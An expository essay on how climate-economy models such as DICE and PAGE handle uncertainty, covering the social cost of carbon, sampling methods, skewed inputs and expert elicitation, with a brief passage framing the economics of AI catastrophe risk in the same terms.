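# Uncertainty in climate-economy models as a precedent for the economics of AI catastrophe

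## What a climate-economy model computes, and how DICE is calibrated

An integrated assessment model combines a model of the economy with a simple model of the climate. Economists use these models to compare the cost of cutting greenhouse-gas emissions with the damage the cuts prevent, and so to work out how deep the cuts should be. They also use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the extra damage caused by emitting one more tonne. *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* (Nordhaus, 2017) reports that by 2017 US agencies had used such estimates in their economic analysis of regulations with more than $1 trillion of benefits.

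*Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling* (Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger, 2024) credits the American economist William Nordhaus with pioneering this approach in 1979. Nordhaus began developing DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, in 1989 and published it in 1992. It became the most widely used model of its kind, and the US government later used DICE and two other models, FUND and PAGE, to calculate its official estimates of the cost of carbon emissions.

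All of these models need numbers that nobody knows well: how far the planet will warm, how fast economies will grow, and what the warming will cost. Nordhaus built DICE to compute one path from a single best guess for each number. The British economist Chris Hope built PAGE to draw the numbers at random and report the spread of results.

### One tonne, from emission to dollars

Suppose a power station emits one extra tonne of CO2 today. The tonne adds to the carbon in the atmosphere, and over the following decades and centuries oceans and land absorb part of it. They absorb a smaller share as emissions mount up. In a comparison of carbon-cycle models cited by Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, 30% of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the air after a century, against 70% of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes. (Those are tonnes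 of carbon. One tonne of carbon corresponds to 3.67 tonnes of CO2, so a cost per tonne of carbon looks almost four times as large as the same cost per tonne of CO2.)

The higher concentration traps more heat. In DICE the extra heat rises with the logarithm of the CO2 concentration, so every doubling adds the same amount. The oceans delay the resulting warming. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from one doubling of atmospheric CO2, is 3.0 °C in DICE-2023, the latest version.

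Next comes the damage function, the equation that turns warming into lost output or welfare. The working-paper version of the model, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, gives it as

$$\Omega = 0.003467\,T^2$$

where $T$ is warming in °C since 1765 and $\Omega$ is the fraction of world output lost. The loss is about 0.3% at 1 °C, 3.1% at 3 °C and 12.5% at 6 °C. Because the curve steepens, the harm from our tonne depends on how warm the world already is. Near 1 °C, further warming costs output at a rate of 0.7% per degree; near 3 °C the rate is 2.1% per degree.

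The tonne therefore causes a long stream of tiny annual losses, most of them decades away. To express the stream as one sum in today's money, economists discount it, usually by the Ramsey rule:

discount rate = pure time preference + elasticity of marginal utility × growth rate of consumption

Pure time preference is the rate at which future welfare is discounted simply because it comes later. The elasticity of marginal utility measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer. With an elasticity of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth about 37% as much to someone whose consumption is twice as high. The second term of the rule therefore gives less weight to a dollar of damage to our descendants if they will be richer than we are.

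Nordhaus's 2016 version of DICE, described in *Projections and Uncertainties About Climate Change* (2016), sets pure time preference at 1.5% a year and the elasticity at 1.45, and projects growth in output per person at 1.9% a year to 2100. If consumption grows at the same pace, the discount rate is 1.5 + 1.45 × 1.9, or about 4.3%, close to the 4¼% average Nordhaus reports. At that rate, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as roughly $15 today, compared with $138 at a 2% rate.

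Few inputs to DICE matter as much as the discount rate. When Barrage and Nordhaus ran DICE-2023 with constant discount rates, the social cost of carbon for 2020 was $32 per tonne of CO2 at 5%, $87 at 3%, $176 at 2% and $485 at 1%.

### The planner's problem

DICE is a standard model of economic growth with a climate attached. An imaginary planner runs the whole world economy and makes two choices in each five-year period: how much to consume, and what fraction of emissions to eliminate. Whatever output remains after consumption becomes new capital, which raises output later. The planner's aim is the largest possible total of discounted welfare:

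$$W=\sum_t L(t)\,\frac{c(t)^{1-\phi}}{1-\phi}\,\Pi(t)$$

Here $L$ is population, $c$ is consumption per person, $\phi$ is the elasticity of marginal utility and $\Pi$ is the discount factor on welfare. In a model that averages welfare over several possible futures, $\phi$ would also set the planner's aversion to risk. A single certain path involves no risk, and Barrage and Nordhaus do not use $\phi$ to represent risk aversion.

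The two choices affect how a small set of stocks changes from one period to the next. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, counts six in DICE-2016: capital; carbon in the atmosphere, the upper ocean and the deep ocean; and the temperatures of the atmosphere and the ocean. DICE-2023 has four carbon reservoirs instead of three. Population, productivity and the CO2 emitted per dollar of output follow paths the modeller fixes in advance.

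Output available for consumption and investment is

$$Q(t)=[1-\Lambda(t)]\,[1-\Omega(t)]\,A(t)\,K(t)^{0.3}\,L(t)^{0.7}$$

where $A$ is productivity and $K$ is capital. Two deductions shrink what the economy would otherwise produce. One is climate damage, $\Omega$. The other is the cost of cutting emissions, which depends on the fraction eliminated, $\mu$:

$$\Lambda(t)=\theta_1(t)\,\mu(t)^{2.6}$$

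In 2020 $\theta_1$ is 0.109, so eliminating all emissions at once would have cost about 11% of world output. Eliminating half would have cost only about 1.8%, because the exponent of 2.6 makes the first cuts cheap. The cost of eliminating all emissions falls to 2.7% of output by 2100, as clean technology gets cheaper and each dollar of output causes fewer emissions.

A higher $\mu$ today lowers output today but also lowers $\Omega$ for centuries. A computer searches for the path of consumption and emission cuts on which no small change would raise $W$.

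The social cost of carbon follows from the same calculation:

$$SCC(t)=-\,\frac{\partial W/\partial E(t)}{\partial W/\partial C(t)}$$

The numerator is the change in total welfare from one more tonne of emissions in period $t$, and the denominator is the change from one more dollar of consumption in that period. Economists call these shadow prices, meaning the welfare that one extra unit of something adds or removes. Dividing the first by the second cancels the units of welfare and leaves dollars per tonne. Cai notes that on the best path, this ratio also equals the carbon tax that would bring about the right emission cuts, unless the planner is already cutting as much as the model allows.

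### One value for every input

Deterministic calibration means running a model once with a single chosen value for every input. These are the main choices in the last two generations of DICE, with the carbon costs that result under current policies:

| | DICE-2016R2 | DICE-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | 3.1 °C | 3.0 °C |
| Damage at 3 °C of warming | 2.0% of output | 3.1% of output |
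| Cost of eliminating all emissions, first period | 7.4% of output | 11% of output |
| Initial yearly fall in CO2 per unit of output | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Discount rate | 4¼% on average to 2100 | 4.5% at first, then falling |
| Social cost of carbon, per tonne of CO2 | $30 (for 2015, in 2010 dollars) | $66 (for 2020, in 2019 dollars) |

The $66 is equivalent to about $242 per tonne of carbon. If the world followed the planner's best path instead, the 2020 figure would be $50 per tonne of CO2, because an extra tonne does less damage in a cooler world. On that path the planner eliminates 39% of emissions by 2050 and 84% by 2100, and warming in 2100 is 2.6 °C, compared with 3.6 °C under current policies.

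The single values come from very different kinds of sources. Climate sensitivity is the middle of the range given by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body. Nordhaus chooses time preference and the elasticity to make interest rates in the model match the returns that investors actually earn, rather than deriving them from physics or ethics. The damage figure is the sum of three parts. Published studies of climate impacts give 1.6% of output at 3 °C, and a study of tipping points (abrupt, hard-to-reverse shifts such as the collapse of an ice sheet) adds another 1%. Barrage and Nordhaus then add 0.5% on their own judgement, for impacts that the studies leave out, so about a sixth of the damage in the best-known climate-economy model is an explicit guess. They also warn that the curve is unsuited to warming above 4 °C.

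Such a choice directly affects the model's estimate of the social cost of carbon. Between two releases of DICE-2016, Nordhaus changed only the damage coefficient, lowering it from 0.236% to 0.227% of income per degree squared. The estimate for 2015 fell from $31.2 to $30.0 per tonne of CO2, a drop of just under 4%, as in the coefficient.

Over longer periods, the best guesses have changed much more. Nordhaus (2018), in *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming*, used the 1992 code to calculate the social cost of carbon it implied for 2015, since DICE did not report one until the 2008 version. The result was about $5 per tonne of CO2 in 2010 dollars, compared with $31 in the 2016 model. Revisions to the carbon cycle, the damage function and the welfare function contributed most to the change, and nearly all the revisions raised the estimate. The main run of the 1992 model implied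 a precise figure but gave no indication that it might be too low by a factor of six.

In a deterministic run, the planner knows the future cost of clean technology and the damage from each level of warming. *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* calls this assumption perfect foresight. DICE-2023 softens it slightly by adjusting the discount rate for uncertain economic growth and for the riskiness of climate investments, but the model still computes a single path. Barrage and Nordhaus concede that a deterministic model with these adjustments cannot fully capture the uncertainty.

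### What a single path leaves out

It helps to separate three kinds of ignorance. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the true value of a fixed number in the model: climate sensitivity has some value, and scientists have not pinned it down. Stochastic risk means random shocks that arrive over time even when every parameter is known, such as a deep recession or the sudden loss of an ice sheet. Structural uncertainty means not knowing whether the model's equations have the right form. Damage may not follow a square law at all, and the carbon cycle in DICE-2016 had a form that Barrage and Nordhaus later replaced. (The vocabulary varies. Nordhaus often writes "structural uncertainty" when he means imprecise parameters within a model, and "model uncertainty" for the differences between models.)

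Modellers usually handle parameter uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain input a probability distribution, then run the model thousands of times, each time with values drawn at random from those distributions. The result is a distribution of carbon costs. It reflects uncertainty only in the inputs they chose to vary, not in the model's equations, which are the same in every run.

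Nordhaus studied how uncertain inputs affect the results of the 2008 and 2016 versions of DICE. For the main 2016 study, he estimated that ordinary Monte Carlo sampling would take about 10 million runs, too many for his software, so he used a grid. He divided the distributions of five uncertain inputs (climate sensitivity, productivity growth, the damage coefficient, the carbon cycle and the decline in CO2 per unit of output) into fifths and ran the model for all 3,125 combinations. A smaller exercise in *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* varied three inputs over 1,000 combinations. The middle 80% of its estimates of the social cost of carbon for 2015 ran from $7 to $77 per tonne of CO2, around a central estimate of $31.

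DICE therefore differs from PAGE in its core design. DICE mainly produces a single path, supplemented by an uncertainty study, whereas PAGE uses random draws to compute its main results.

This matters because the average of many runs can differ from the result of one run at average inputs. In the study with 3,125 combinations, the mean social cost of carbon was $34.5 per tonne of CO2, about 15% above the best-guess figure of $30.0. The main reason is curvature. Suppose warming is equally likely to be 2 °C or 4 °C. The DICE-2023 damage function puts the losses at 1.4% and 5.5% of output, which average 3.5%. The loss at the average warming of 3 °C is lower, at 3.1%, because damage rises more between 3 °C and 4 °C than between 2 °C and 3 °C.

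The gap widens if the single run uses the most likely value of each input (the mode) and the distributions are skewed. Nordhaus's best guesses are means, which avoids this problem, but many people take "best guess" to mean "most likely". His distribution for climate sensitivity has a long upper tail, with a mean of 3.13 °C, a median of 3.03 °C and a mode, calculated from his parameters, of 2.82 °C. If CO2 settles at double its preindustrial level, the damage coefficient from the same study implies damage of 1.8% of output at the most likely sensitivity and 2.2% at the mean, while the average damage over the whole distribution is 2.4%. Even if the science were right, a single run at the most likely value would understate expected damage by about a quarter.

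### The same question for AI

Advanced AI could speed up growth but might also cause a catastrophe, and economists have begun to ask how much growth a society should give up, or how much money it should spend, to make that catastrophe less likely. Most parts of DICE have a counterpart in this problem. The growth or money given up replaces the abatement cost, the loss in a catastrophe replaces climate damage, and someone still has to choose a discount rate. The weakest part is the link between these sacrifices and safety. Climate modellers can at least check their estimates of climate sensitivity against physics and past temperatures, but no comparable record shows how much a year's delay, or a billion dollars of safety research, would reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe.

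## How the PAGE model turns input ranges into a distribution of carbon costs

Nordhaus picks one value for each input, whereas Hope picks a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect) then draws values at random within those limits. By 2009, economists had only ever run it this way, according to *calculating benefits of climate policy* (2009), a report by the US think tank C2ES.

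Hope (2006) argued in *The Marginal Impact of CO2 from PAGE2002* that a single best guess "could be dangerously misleading", because every aspect of climate change is deeply uncertain. PAGE2002 has about 80 uncertain inputs, 31 of which affect the carbon cost. Its successor, PAGE09, has 112, 46 of which affect the carbon cost (Hope 2015, *Modelling the Risks of Climate Change*). Most of the remaining inputs describe the cost of cutting emissions or adapting to warming.

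### Three numbers for each input

The three numbers define a triangular distribution. Probability rises in a straight line from zero at the minimum to a peak at the most likely value (the mode), then falls in a straight line to zero at the maximum. The mean is the average of the three numbers. For climate sensitivity in PAGE2002, the three numbers are 1.5, 2.5 and 5 °C, so the mean is 3 °C.

The table gives the minimum, mode and maximum, in that order, for some inputs. The PAGE09 values come from Hope (2011), *The Social Cost of CO2 from the PAGE09 Model*.

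| Input | PAGE2002 | PAGE09 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity, °C | 1.5, 2.5, 5 | calculated from two other inputs |
| Damage exponent | 1, 1.3, 3 | 1.5, 2, 3 |
| Warming at which a discontinuity becomes possible, °C | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Chance of a discontinuity for each further degree, % | 1, 10, 20 | 10, 20, 30 |
| Loss if it happens, % of EU output | 5, 10, 20 | 5, 15, 25 |
| Pure time preference, % a year | 3 (fixed) | 0.1, 1, 2 |

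The damage exponent controls how steeply losses rise with warming. For each of eight world regions, PAGE2002 computes

$$\text{share of output lost} = W\left(\frac{I}{2.5}\right)^{n}$$

where $I$ is the region's warming, in °C, above the level it can tolerate without loss, $W$ is the loss when $I$ is 2.5 °C, and $n$ is the exponent. (Adaptation then reduces the result.) In the EU the most likely value of $W$ is 0.6% of output for economic damage and 0.7% for harm to health and ecosystems. When $I$ is 5 °C, an exponent of 1 doubles the benchmark loss, an exponent of 1.3 multiplies it by about 2.5, and an exponent of 3 multiplies it by 8.

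Hope uses "discontinuity" to mean a tipping point such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. At the modal values in PAGE2002, a discontinuity is impossible until the world has warmed by 5 °C. Its probability is 10% at 6 °C and 20% at 7 °C, and the EU loses a tenth of its output if it happens.

Many of the triangular distributions are skewed. The mode of the damage exponent is close to the minimum, so 85% of draws fall above the mode. For climate sensitivity, 71% do. If the two inputs are independent, about 61% of draws have both above their modes and only 4% have both below. A run that uses the most likely value of each input is therefore rather optimistic compared with the full distributions.

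### Drawing the values

Hope uses Latin hypercube sampling, a refinement of Monte Carlo simulation that spreads the draws evenly over each input's range. Plain Monte Carlo simulation would make each draw without regard to the others.

For a study with five runs, the computer cuts the distribution of climate sensitivity into five slices of equal probability, with boundaries at 2.34, 2.71, 3.13 and 3.68 °C. It draws one value at random from each slice and does the same for every other input. It then assigns each input's five values to the runs in random order, one per run. This ensures that every input has exactly one value from its top fifth. With plain random draws, there is a one-in-three chance that none of the five runs would have a climate sensitivity above 3.68 °C. A study with 100,000 runs uses 100,000 slices.

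Latin hypercube sampling makes it practical to run a model with dozens of uncertain inputs. Nordhaus's grid, which divided each of five inputs into fifths, took 3,125 runs. The same grid for the 31 inputs in PAGE2002 would need about 5 × 10²¹. Latin hypercube sampling covers each input's range evenly but combines the values at random, so a rare combination, such as high climate sensitivity with a low threshold for a discontinuity, may appear in only a few runs.

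### Two emission paths on the same draws

For each set of values, PAGE uses emissions to calculate the concentration of greenhouse gases, the warming in each region and the resulting losses at ten dates up to 2200, then discounts the losses and adds them up. Growth, population and emissions without new climate policy follow one fixed scenario in every run. Nordhaus's uncertainty study, by contrast, varied productivity growth.

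To find the cost of carbon, Hope calculates damage twice, with different emissions in a single year. In PAGE2002 he lowered emissions in 2001 by 10% of the previous year's level, or 800 million tonnes of carbon, and left other years unchanged. Discounted damage fell by $15.5 billion on average, which divided by 800 million gives $19 per tonne of carbon. For PAGE09 he changed emissions in 2009 by 100 billion tonnes of CO2 and divided the difference in damage by 100 billion. That is more than two years of world emissions, but at mean inputs, changes of 1, 10 and 100 billion tonnes gave costs per tonne within 1% of each other.

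Both emission paths must use the same draws. Hope (2011) explains in *The PAGE09 Integrated Assessment Model* that a single run computes the results of two policies and the difference between them. Total damage in PAGE09 averages about $400 trillion, with a standard deviation of $520 trillion, while the 100 billion tonnes add only about $10 trillion. His results imply that 10,000 separate draws for each path would have given a standard error of about $74 on a carbon cost of $102 per tonne of CO2. With shared draws, most of the sampling error cancels and the standard error is $2.6.

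### The resulting distributions

PAGE2002 gave a mean of $19 per tonne of carbon, or about $5 per tonne of CO2, in 2000 dollars. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile was $4 to $51 per tonne of carbon.

Hope (2011), in *New Insights from the PAGE09 Model*, reports a mean of $106 per tonne of CO2 in 2005 dollars, from 100,000 runs. The median is $51 and the 5 to 95% range is $12 to $290. The mean equals about $390 per tonne of carbon, roughly twenty times the earlier figure. Much of that increase comes from a lower rate of time preference and from valuing damage at EU incomes, rather than from new climate science.

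The headline figure from PAGE09 is the mean cost, $106 per tonne, which is twice the median. More than three-quarters of the runs gave a lower cost, since the 75th percentile is $99. When Hope left out the most expensive 1% of runs, the mean fell to $84. Those 1,000 runs average about $2,300 per tonne and account for about a fifth of the original mean.

Most of the extreme values arise when the extra emissions bring a discontinuity forward, for example from 2100 to 2075. This happened in about 3% of runs. In PAGE2002, Hope included the expected loss from a discontinuity in every run, calculated as its probability multiplied by its cost. In PAGE09, he compares the probability with a random number between 0 and 1 to determine whether the discontinuity happens in each run. The highest carbon costs are about $10,000 per tonne of CO2 in PAGE09, compared with about $1,000 in PAGE2002 with the inputs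 Hope supplied for the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of climate economics.

This change in method should lengthen the tail far more than it moves the mean, because it concentrates the same expected loss in fewer runs. The size of the emission change has a similar effect. An extra 1 billion tonnes would bring a discontinuity forward in about 3 runs out of 10,000 instead of 300, but at a hundred times the cost per tonne. The mean would hardly change, but the top 1% of runs would account for more of it. The figure of one-fifth therefore partly reflects how Hope set up the calculation, rather than climate risk alone.

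A mean that depends on rare runs also takes many runs to estimate. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of runs. For PAGE09 that is 270/√100,000, or about $0.85. Hope reports $0.75, which does not match his standard deviation. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is about $1.70. With 1,000 runs it would be about $17, and halving any margin takes four times as many runs.

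The margin of error covers only random sampling. A hundred million runs would estimate the mean to within a few cents, but they would not make the triangular input distributions any more accurate.

### Why the mean exceeds the best guess

Dietz, Hope and Patmore (2007), in *Some Economics of 'Dangerous' Climate Change*, used PAGE2002 to estimate the total cost of climate change rather than the cost of one tonne. To test how much sampling affects the estimate, they ran the model with every uncertain input at its mode, then with every input at its mean, and then with the full distributions. They found that the treatment of risk and of extreme damage could change the estimate by about as much as the choice of discount rate.

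Comparing those runs separates the two effects described earlier for DICE. Replacing the modes with means shows the effect of skewed inputs, and replacing the means with the full distributions shows the effect of convexity, the upward curve of the damage function.

A small example with PAGE2002's own distributions shows how much each contributes. Suppose CO2 settles at 2.8 times its preindustrial level. That is one and a half doublings, so eventual warming is 1.5 times the climate sensitivity, $S$. Ignore adaptation and tolerable warming, and measure damage as a multiple of the loss at 2.5 °C:

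$$\text{damage}=\left(\frac{1.5\,S}{2.5}\right)^{n}=(0.6\,S)^{n}$$

At the modes, $S$ is 2.5 and $n$ is 1.3, so damage is 1.5^1.3, or about 1.7. At the means, $S$ is 3 and $n$ is 1.77, so damage is 1.8^1.77, or about 2.8. Averaging damage over the full distributions of $S$ and $n$, drawn independently, gives about 3.1.

The modal run therefore understates expected damage by at least 45%. About four-fifths of the shortfall comes from skew and the rest from convexity. A modeller limited to one run would get much closer to expected damage by setting the inputs to their means instead of their modes.

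When Hope ran the full PAGE09 model with every input set to its mean, the carbon cost was only about $50 per tonne of CO2, compared with an average of $102 over 10,000 runs. Skew in the inputs cannot explain the difference, because the single run already used their means. About half of the expected cost comes from the way the model's equations respond to variation around those means.

Discontinuities are one source of this. In PAGE2002, the temperature threshold for a discontinuity has a mode and a mean of 5 °C. If the world has warmed by exactly 5 °C, a single run using either value shows no loss from a discontinuity. But the threshold is lower in half of all draws, and the average loss across all draws is 0.6% of EU output.

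PAGE09 also varies the discount rate, through time preference and the elasticity of marginal utility. The carbon cost rises faster and faster as the discount rate falls, so averaging the costs over a range of rates gives a higher figure than using the middle rate. In the DICE-2023 runs at constant rates, the costs at 1% and 3% average $286 per tonne of CO2, compared with $176 at 2%.

A run of PAGE09 with every input at its mode would start from an even lower climate sensitivity. The model computes sensitivity from the warming after 70 years of steadily rising CO2 (minimum 1, mode 1.3, maximum 2.8 °C) and the time the climate takes to respond (10, 30, 65 years). Setting both to their modes gives a sensitivity of 2.1 °C, whereas the sensitivities PAGE09 generates have a mode of about 2.6 °C and a mean of 3.0 °C, which shows that the most likely inputs do not always produce the most likely output.

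### The same shape in the published estimates

A similar gap appears when economists pool the results of many studies. *The Marginal Costs of Carbon Dioxide Emissions* (Tol, 2003) collected 88 estimates from 22 studies. Most gave only a best guess, so Tol, the economist behind FUND, turned each of these into a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to the estimate. He then weighted the studies for quality and age and added the distributions. In the combined distribution, the most likely cost (the mode) is $5 per tonne of carbon, about one-twentieth of the mean of $104, and the 95th percentile is $446. Per tonne of CO2, these figures are about $1, $28 and $122.

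Part of this spread comes from disagreement about discounting rather than ignorance about the climate. Among studies that used a pure rate of time preference of 3%, the 90th percentile was $27 per tonne of carbon. At 1% it was $140, and at zero or below it was $1,478.

The literature has since grown much larger. *Meta-emulation* (Tol, 2025) uses 14,152 estimates from 446 papers, with a mode of $75 to $100 and a mean of about $400 per tonne of carbon, in 2024 dollars. The distribution is still strongly right-skewed, but the mean is now four or five times the mode, down from twenty times.

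But a collection of published estimates is a poor substitute for a probability distribution. Researchers reuse one another's assumptions, and some journals may favour higher figures. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (2024), which puts the overall mean at $207 per tonne of carbon, finds evidence of this preference.

### Independence, hard limits and judgement

PAGE's own distribution depends on the triangles, and these have several weaknesses.

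Nearly all the inputs in PAGE09 are independent, so a high draw for one does not make a high draw for another more likely. In the worked example, average damage is 3.1 with independent inputs, but it would be about 4.0 if climate sensitivity and the damage exponent rose and fell in perfect step.

Independence is probably reasonable for that pair, since one is about physics and the other about economics. It is harder to defend for the inputs that set how vulnerable each region is. If warming turns out to harm India more than economists expect, they have probably underestimated the harm to Africa too. With independent draws, a high value for one region tends to offset a low value for another, which makes the world total look more certain than it is. But specifying the links would be laborious, because 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs. In a 2015 presentation, Hope lists the growing number of correlations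 as one of the complications of modelling damage in finer categories.

The end points are also hard limits. In PAGE2002, a climate sensitivity above 5 °C has zero probability, and one above 4.5 °C has a probability of only 3%. Yet the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change said in 2007 that studies did not rule out 6 °C or more. Hope's technical description of PAGE09 acknowledges that the old triangular distribution left no room for a long right tail. The new formula produces one, but it still ends at 7.2 °C, when both inputs are at their maximum.

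PAGE09 limits damage as well. Losses grow more slowly once they pass a set share of consumption (most likely 30%), and they can never exceed total consumption. Hope also caps the total discounted cost at a "statistical value of civilisation", most likely $50,000 trillion. In his 10,000 runs, the largest total was a little over $7,000 trillion, below even the minimum value of the cap, so the cap made no difference.

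Limits like these guarantee that the mean is finite and converges as the number of runs grows. They also exclude, by assumption, the outcomes that might matter most. Dietz therefore used fat-tailed distributions in a probabilistic model of this type in *High impact, low probability?* to test how much the results depend on extreme events.

Most importantly, someone has to choose the three numbers. Hope could take them from the Panel's reports for many of the physical inputs. He had much less evidence for damage, and he says that the minimum and maximum values, especially for the regions, involve "a large amount of judgement". Even where studies exist, a range may be too narrow. Dietz and colleagues point out that modellers often build distributions from the best guesses of different studies and ignore the uncertainty within each study.

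PAGE2002 uses the same damage exponent as the 1995 version of the model. Dietz and colleagues, including Hope, call the exponent "essentially assumed", because there are very few studies of damage at 4 to 5 °C of warming and beyond. They describe the equation for discontinuities as "a genuine guesstimate", and say that this is why its ranges are so wide.

Even those ranges may have been too narrow. With the modal inputs in PAGE2002, the chance of a discontinuity at 6 °C of warming was 10%. After Hope consulted newer studies for PAGE09, the modal inputs gave a 60% chance. Fewer than two in a thousand draws from the PAGE2002 distributions would have given a chance that high.

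## Expert judgement as a source of damage distributions

Hope had so few studies of extreme warming to draw on because most economists estimate the loss from a doubling of CO2. Most of their estimates therefore fall around 3 °C, as Howard and Sylvan (2021) point out in *Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change*. Historical records cannot fill the gap, since no modern economy has lived through 5 °C of warming. Cai describes a curve proposed by the economist Martin Weitzman that implies a loss of half of output at 6 °C, four times the figure in DICE-2023, and no observation exists that could settle which is closer.

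Modellers such as Nordhaus and Hope therefore have to rely on judgement. They can use their own or turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities or ranges.

### From opinions to a distribution

The researcher first chooses experts, preferably by a rule that ignores their views, such as a count of publications. Each expert then gives percentiles instead of a single figure. If an expert's 95th percentile for the loss at 3 °C is 20% of output, she sees a 5% chance of a greater loss. Howard and Sylvan asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles before the median, because people who begin with a central figure tend to stay too close to it.

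Such ranges are useful only if experts can judge their own uncertainty. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, devised a way to test this. The researcher asks the real questions along with "seed" questions, whose answers she knows and the experts do not. If an expert gives a 5th and a 95th percentile for each of 20 seed questions, about two of the true values should fall outside his ranges. If six do, he is probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would miss that many only about 1% of the time. Cooke's method gives the most weight to well-calibrated experts with narrow ranges, and it can give the worst performers no weight.

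*The Social Cost of Carbon* used scored experts of this kind to project long-term economic growth and emissions. Damage from extreme warming is harder to estimate this way because there are no past cases from which to write closely matching seed questions. Howard and Sylvan report that in 2017 the US National Academies of Sciences recommended elicitation for growth and emissions but advised caution in using it for damage.

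The last step is to combine the answers, and here the method matters a great deal. Take two experts who assign these probabilities to three possible losses:

| Loss of output | Expert A | Expert B | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| 6% | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Expert A's median estimate of the loss is 2% and expert B's is 6%. Averaging the medians gives a loss of 4% and leaves out the possibility of losing 30%. Averaging the distributions keeps that possibility, with a probability of 10%, and gives an expected loss of 6.2%. The 30% outcome accounts for almost half of that expected loss.

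Weighting the experts by performance would change the tail again. If B did badly on the seed questions and received a weight of one-tenth, the chance of a 30% loss would fall to 2% and the expected loss to about 3.2%. If A did badly instead and received that weight, the chance would be 18% and the expected loss 9.2%.

### Nordhaus's nineteen experts

For *Expert opinion on climate change* (Nordhaus, 1994), Nordhaus interviewed 19 natural and social scientists about the economic effects of warming. *Climate Change Policy* (Roughgarden and Schneider, 1999) reproduces the figures from the 18 who answered the questions on lost output. Their best guesses of the loss ranged from zero to 21% of world output for 3 °C of warming by 2090, and from 0.8% to 62% for 6 °C by the same date.

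Best guesses of losses differed sharply between disciplines. At 3 °C, the average was 13% among natural scientists, 6.6% among environmental economists and 1.5% among the others, most of them mainstream economists. At 6 °C, the averages were 38.5%, 13.3% and 3.9%. But these groups were tiny. The averages match a split of two natural scientists, three environmental economists and 13 others. One environmental economist answered 16.3% for 3 °C, while the other two answered below 2%. The survey shows that some well-informed people expected very large losses, but it is weak evidence of what natural scientists in general believed.

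When Nordhaus used the survey in an uncertainty analysis of DICE, he left out the three highest and three lowest answers. This halved the average best guess of damage at 3 °C of warming, from 3.6% to 1.8%, and removed the answers of both natural scientists.

Roughgarden and Schneider included all 18 experts, fitting a skewed curve to each one's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and averaging the curves with equal weights. The combined distribution gives a more than 10% chance that 3 °C of warming would cost over a tenth of world output. At 6 °C the median loss is about 6%, but there is a 4% chance of losing half of output.

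They then ran DICE 1,000 times with damage functions drawn from these distributions. The original model had recommended a carbon tax of $5 per tonne of carbon for 1995, in 1990 dollars. The new runs gave a median of $23, a mean of $40 and a 95th percentile of $193. (Per tonne of CO2, these are about $1.40, $6, $11 and $53.) Only a third of the gap between the original tax and the new mean came from the experts' higher average damage estimates. The rest came from the model's nonlinear response to the spread of their answers, the same effect that separates the mean from the best guess in PAGE.

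### Larger surveys

For *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2018), Pindyck asked experts directly about economic outcomes instead of using a damage function. In 2016 he emailed 6,833 researchers who had published highly cited work on climate change. He asked for the probability that, without further steps to cut emissions, climate change would reduce world GDP in 2066 by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Curves fitted to 534 sets of answers gave about a 26% chance of a loss of 20% or more.

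Climate scientists were again gloomier than economists, but by much less than in 1994. Their most likely loss averaged 12.1%, compared with 8.6% among economists. (The questions differ, so the two surveys do not show that opinions converged.)

Pindyck also calculated an average cost of carbon by dividing the benefit of preventing a loss of 20% or more by the emission cuts needed to prevent it. The result for all respondents was $209 to $295 per tonne of CO2, depending on the curve he fitted. For those who rated their confidence in their own probabilities at 3 or more out of 5, it was $108 to $138. When he also discarded more of the outlying answers, it fell to between $67 and $86. Deciding whose answers to count thus changed the estimate by a factor of about three, and confidence is a poor guide for that decision. Cooke's method would have tested whether the confident respondents were more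 accurate.

Howard and Sylvan surveyed only economists. They invited 2,169 who had published on climate change in leading journals. Of these, 738 took part, though only 212 to 342 answered each numerical question. The table compares the respondents' estimates of lost output with the DICE-2023 damage function.

| Warming and year | Median answer | Mean answer | DICE-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 °C, 2025 | 1% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
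| 3 °C, 2075 | 5% | 8.5% | 3.1% |
| 5 °C, 2130 | 10% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| 7 °C, 2220 | 20% | 25.2% | 17.0% |

The medians are well above DICE at low warming but only slightly above it at 5 °C and 7 °C. Losses in the survey rise less steeply than the square of warming, as they did in Nordhaus's survey. So the typical economist in this sample does not expect damage to accelerate sharply at high temperatures, at least over the long periods in these scenarios, which allow time to adapt. The higher means reflect a minority with much worse expectations. An earlier survey of 365 economists, which the Institute for Policy Integrity published in 2015, asked more directly about severe losses. On average, respondents gave a chance of more than 20% that 3 °C of warming would cost at least a quarter of world output.

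Such answers are hard to assess. For 1.2 °C of warming in 2025, only four years after the survey, they ranged from a gain of 2% to a loss of 45%, even excluding the most extreme 1%. Howard and Sylvan considered these losses implausible. They discarded answers below the 5th and above the 95th percentile and relied mainly on medians. This is a reasonable way to guard against careless answers, but it also discards any well-founded warning from a small minority. Researchers can recognise an absurd answer about 2025 but have no similar check on answers about 7 °C of warming.

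Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) used experts differently in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*. They wrote to 176 researchers who had published estimates of the social cost of carbon; 68 replied, 48 of them in full. These 48 put the average published estimate for 2020 at $60 per tonne of CO2 and their own best estimate at $142. They attributed about $16 of the $82 difference to the damage function and most of the rest to other features of the models and to discounting.

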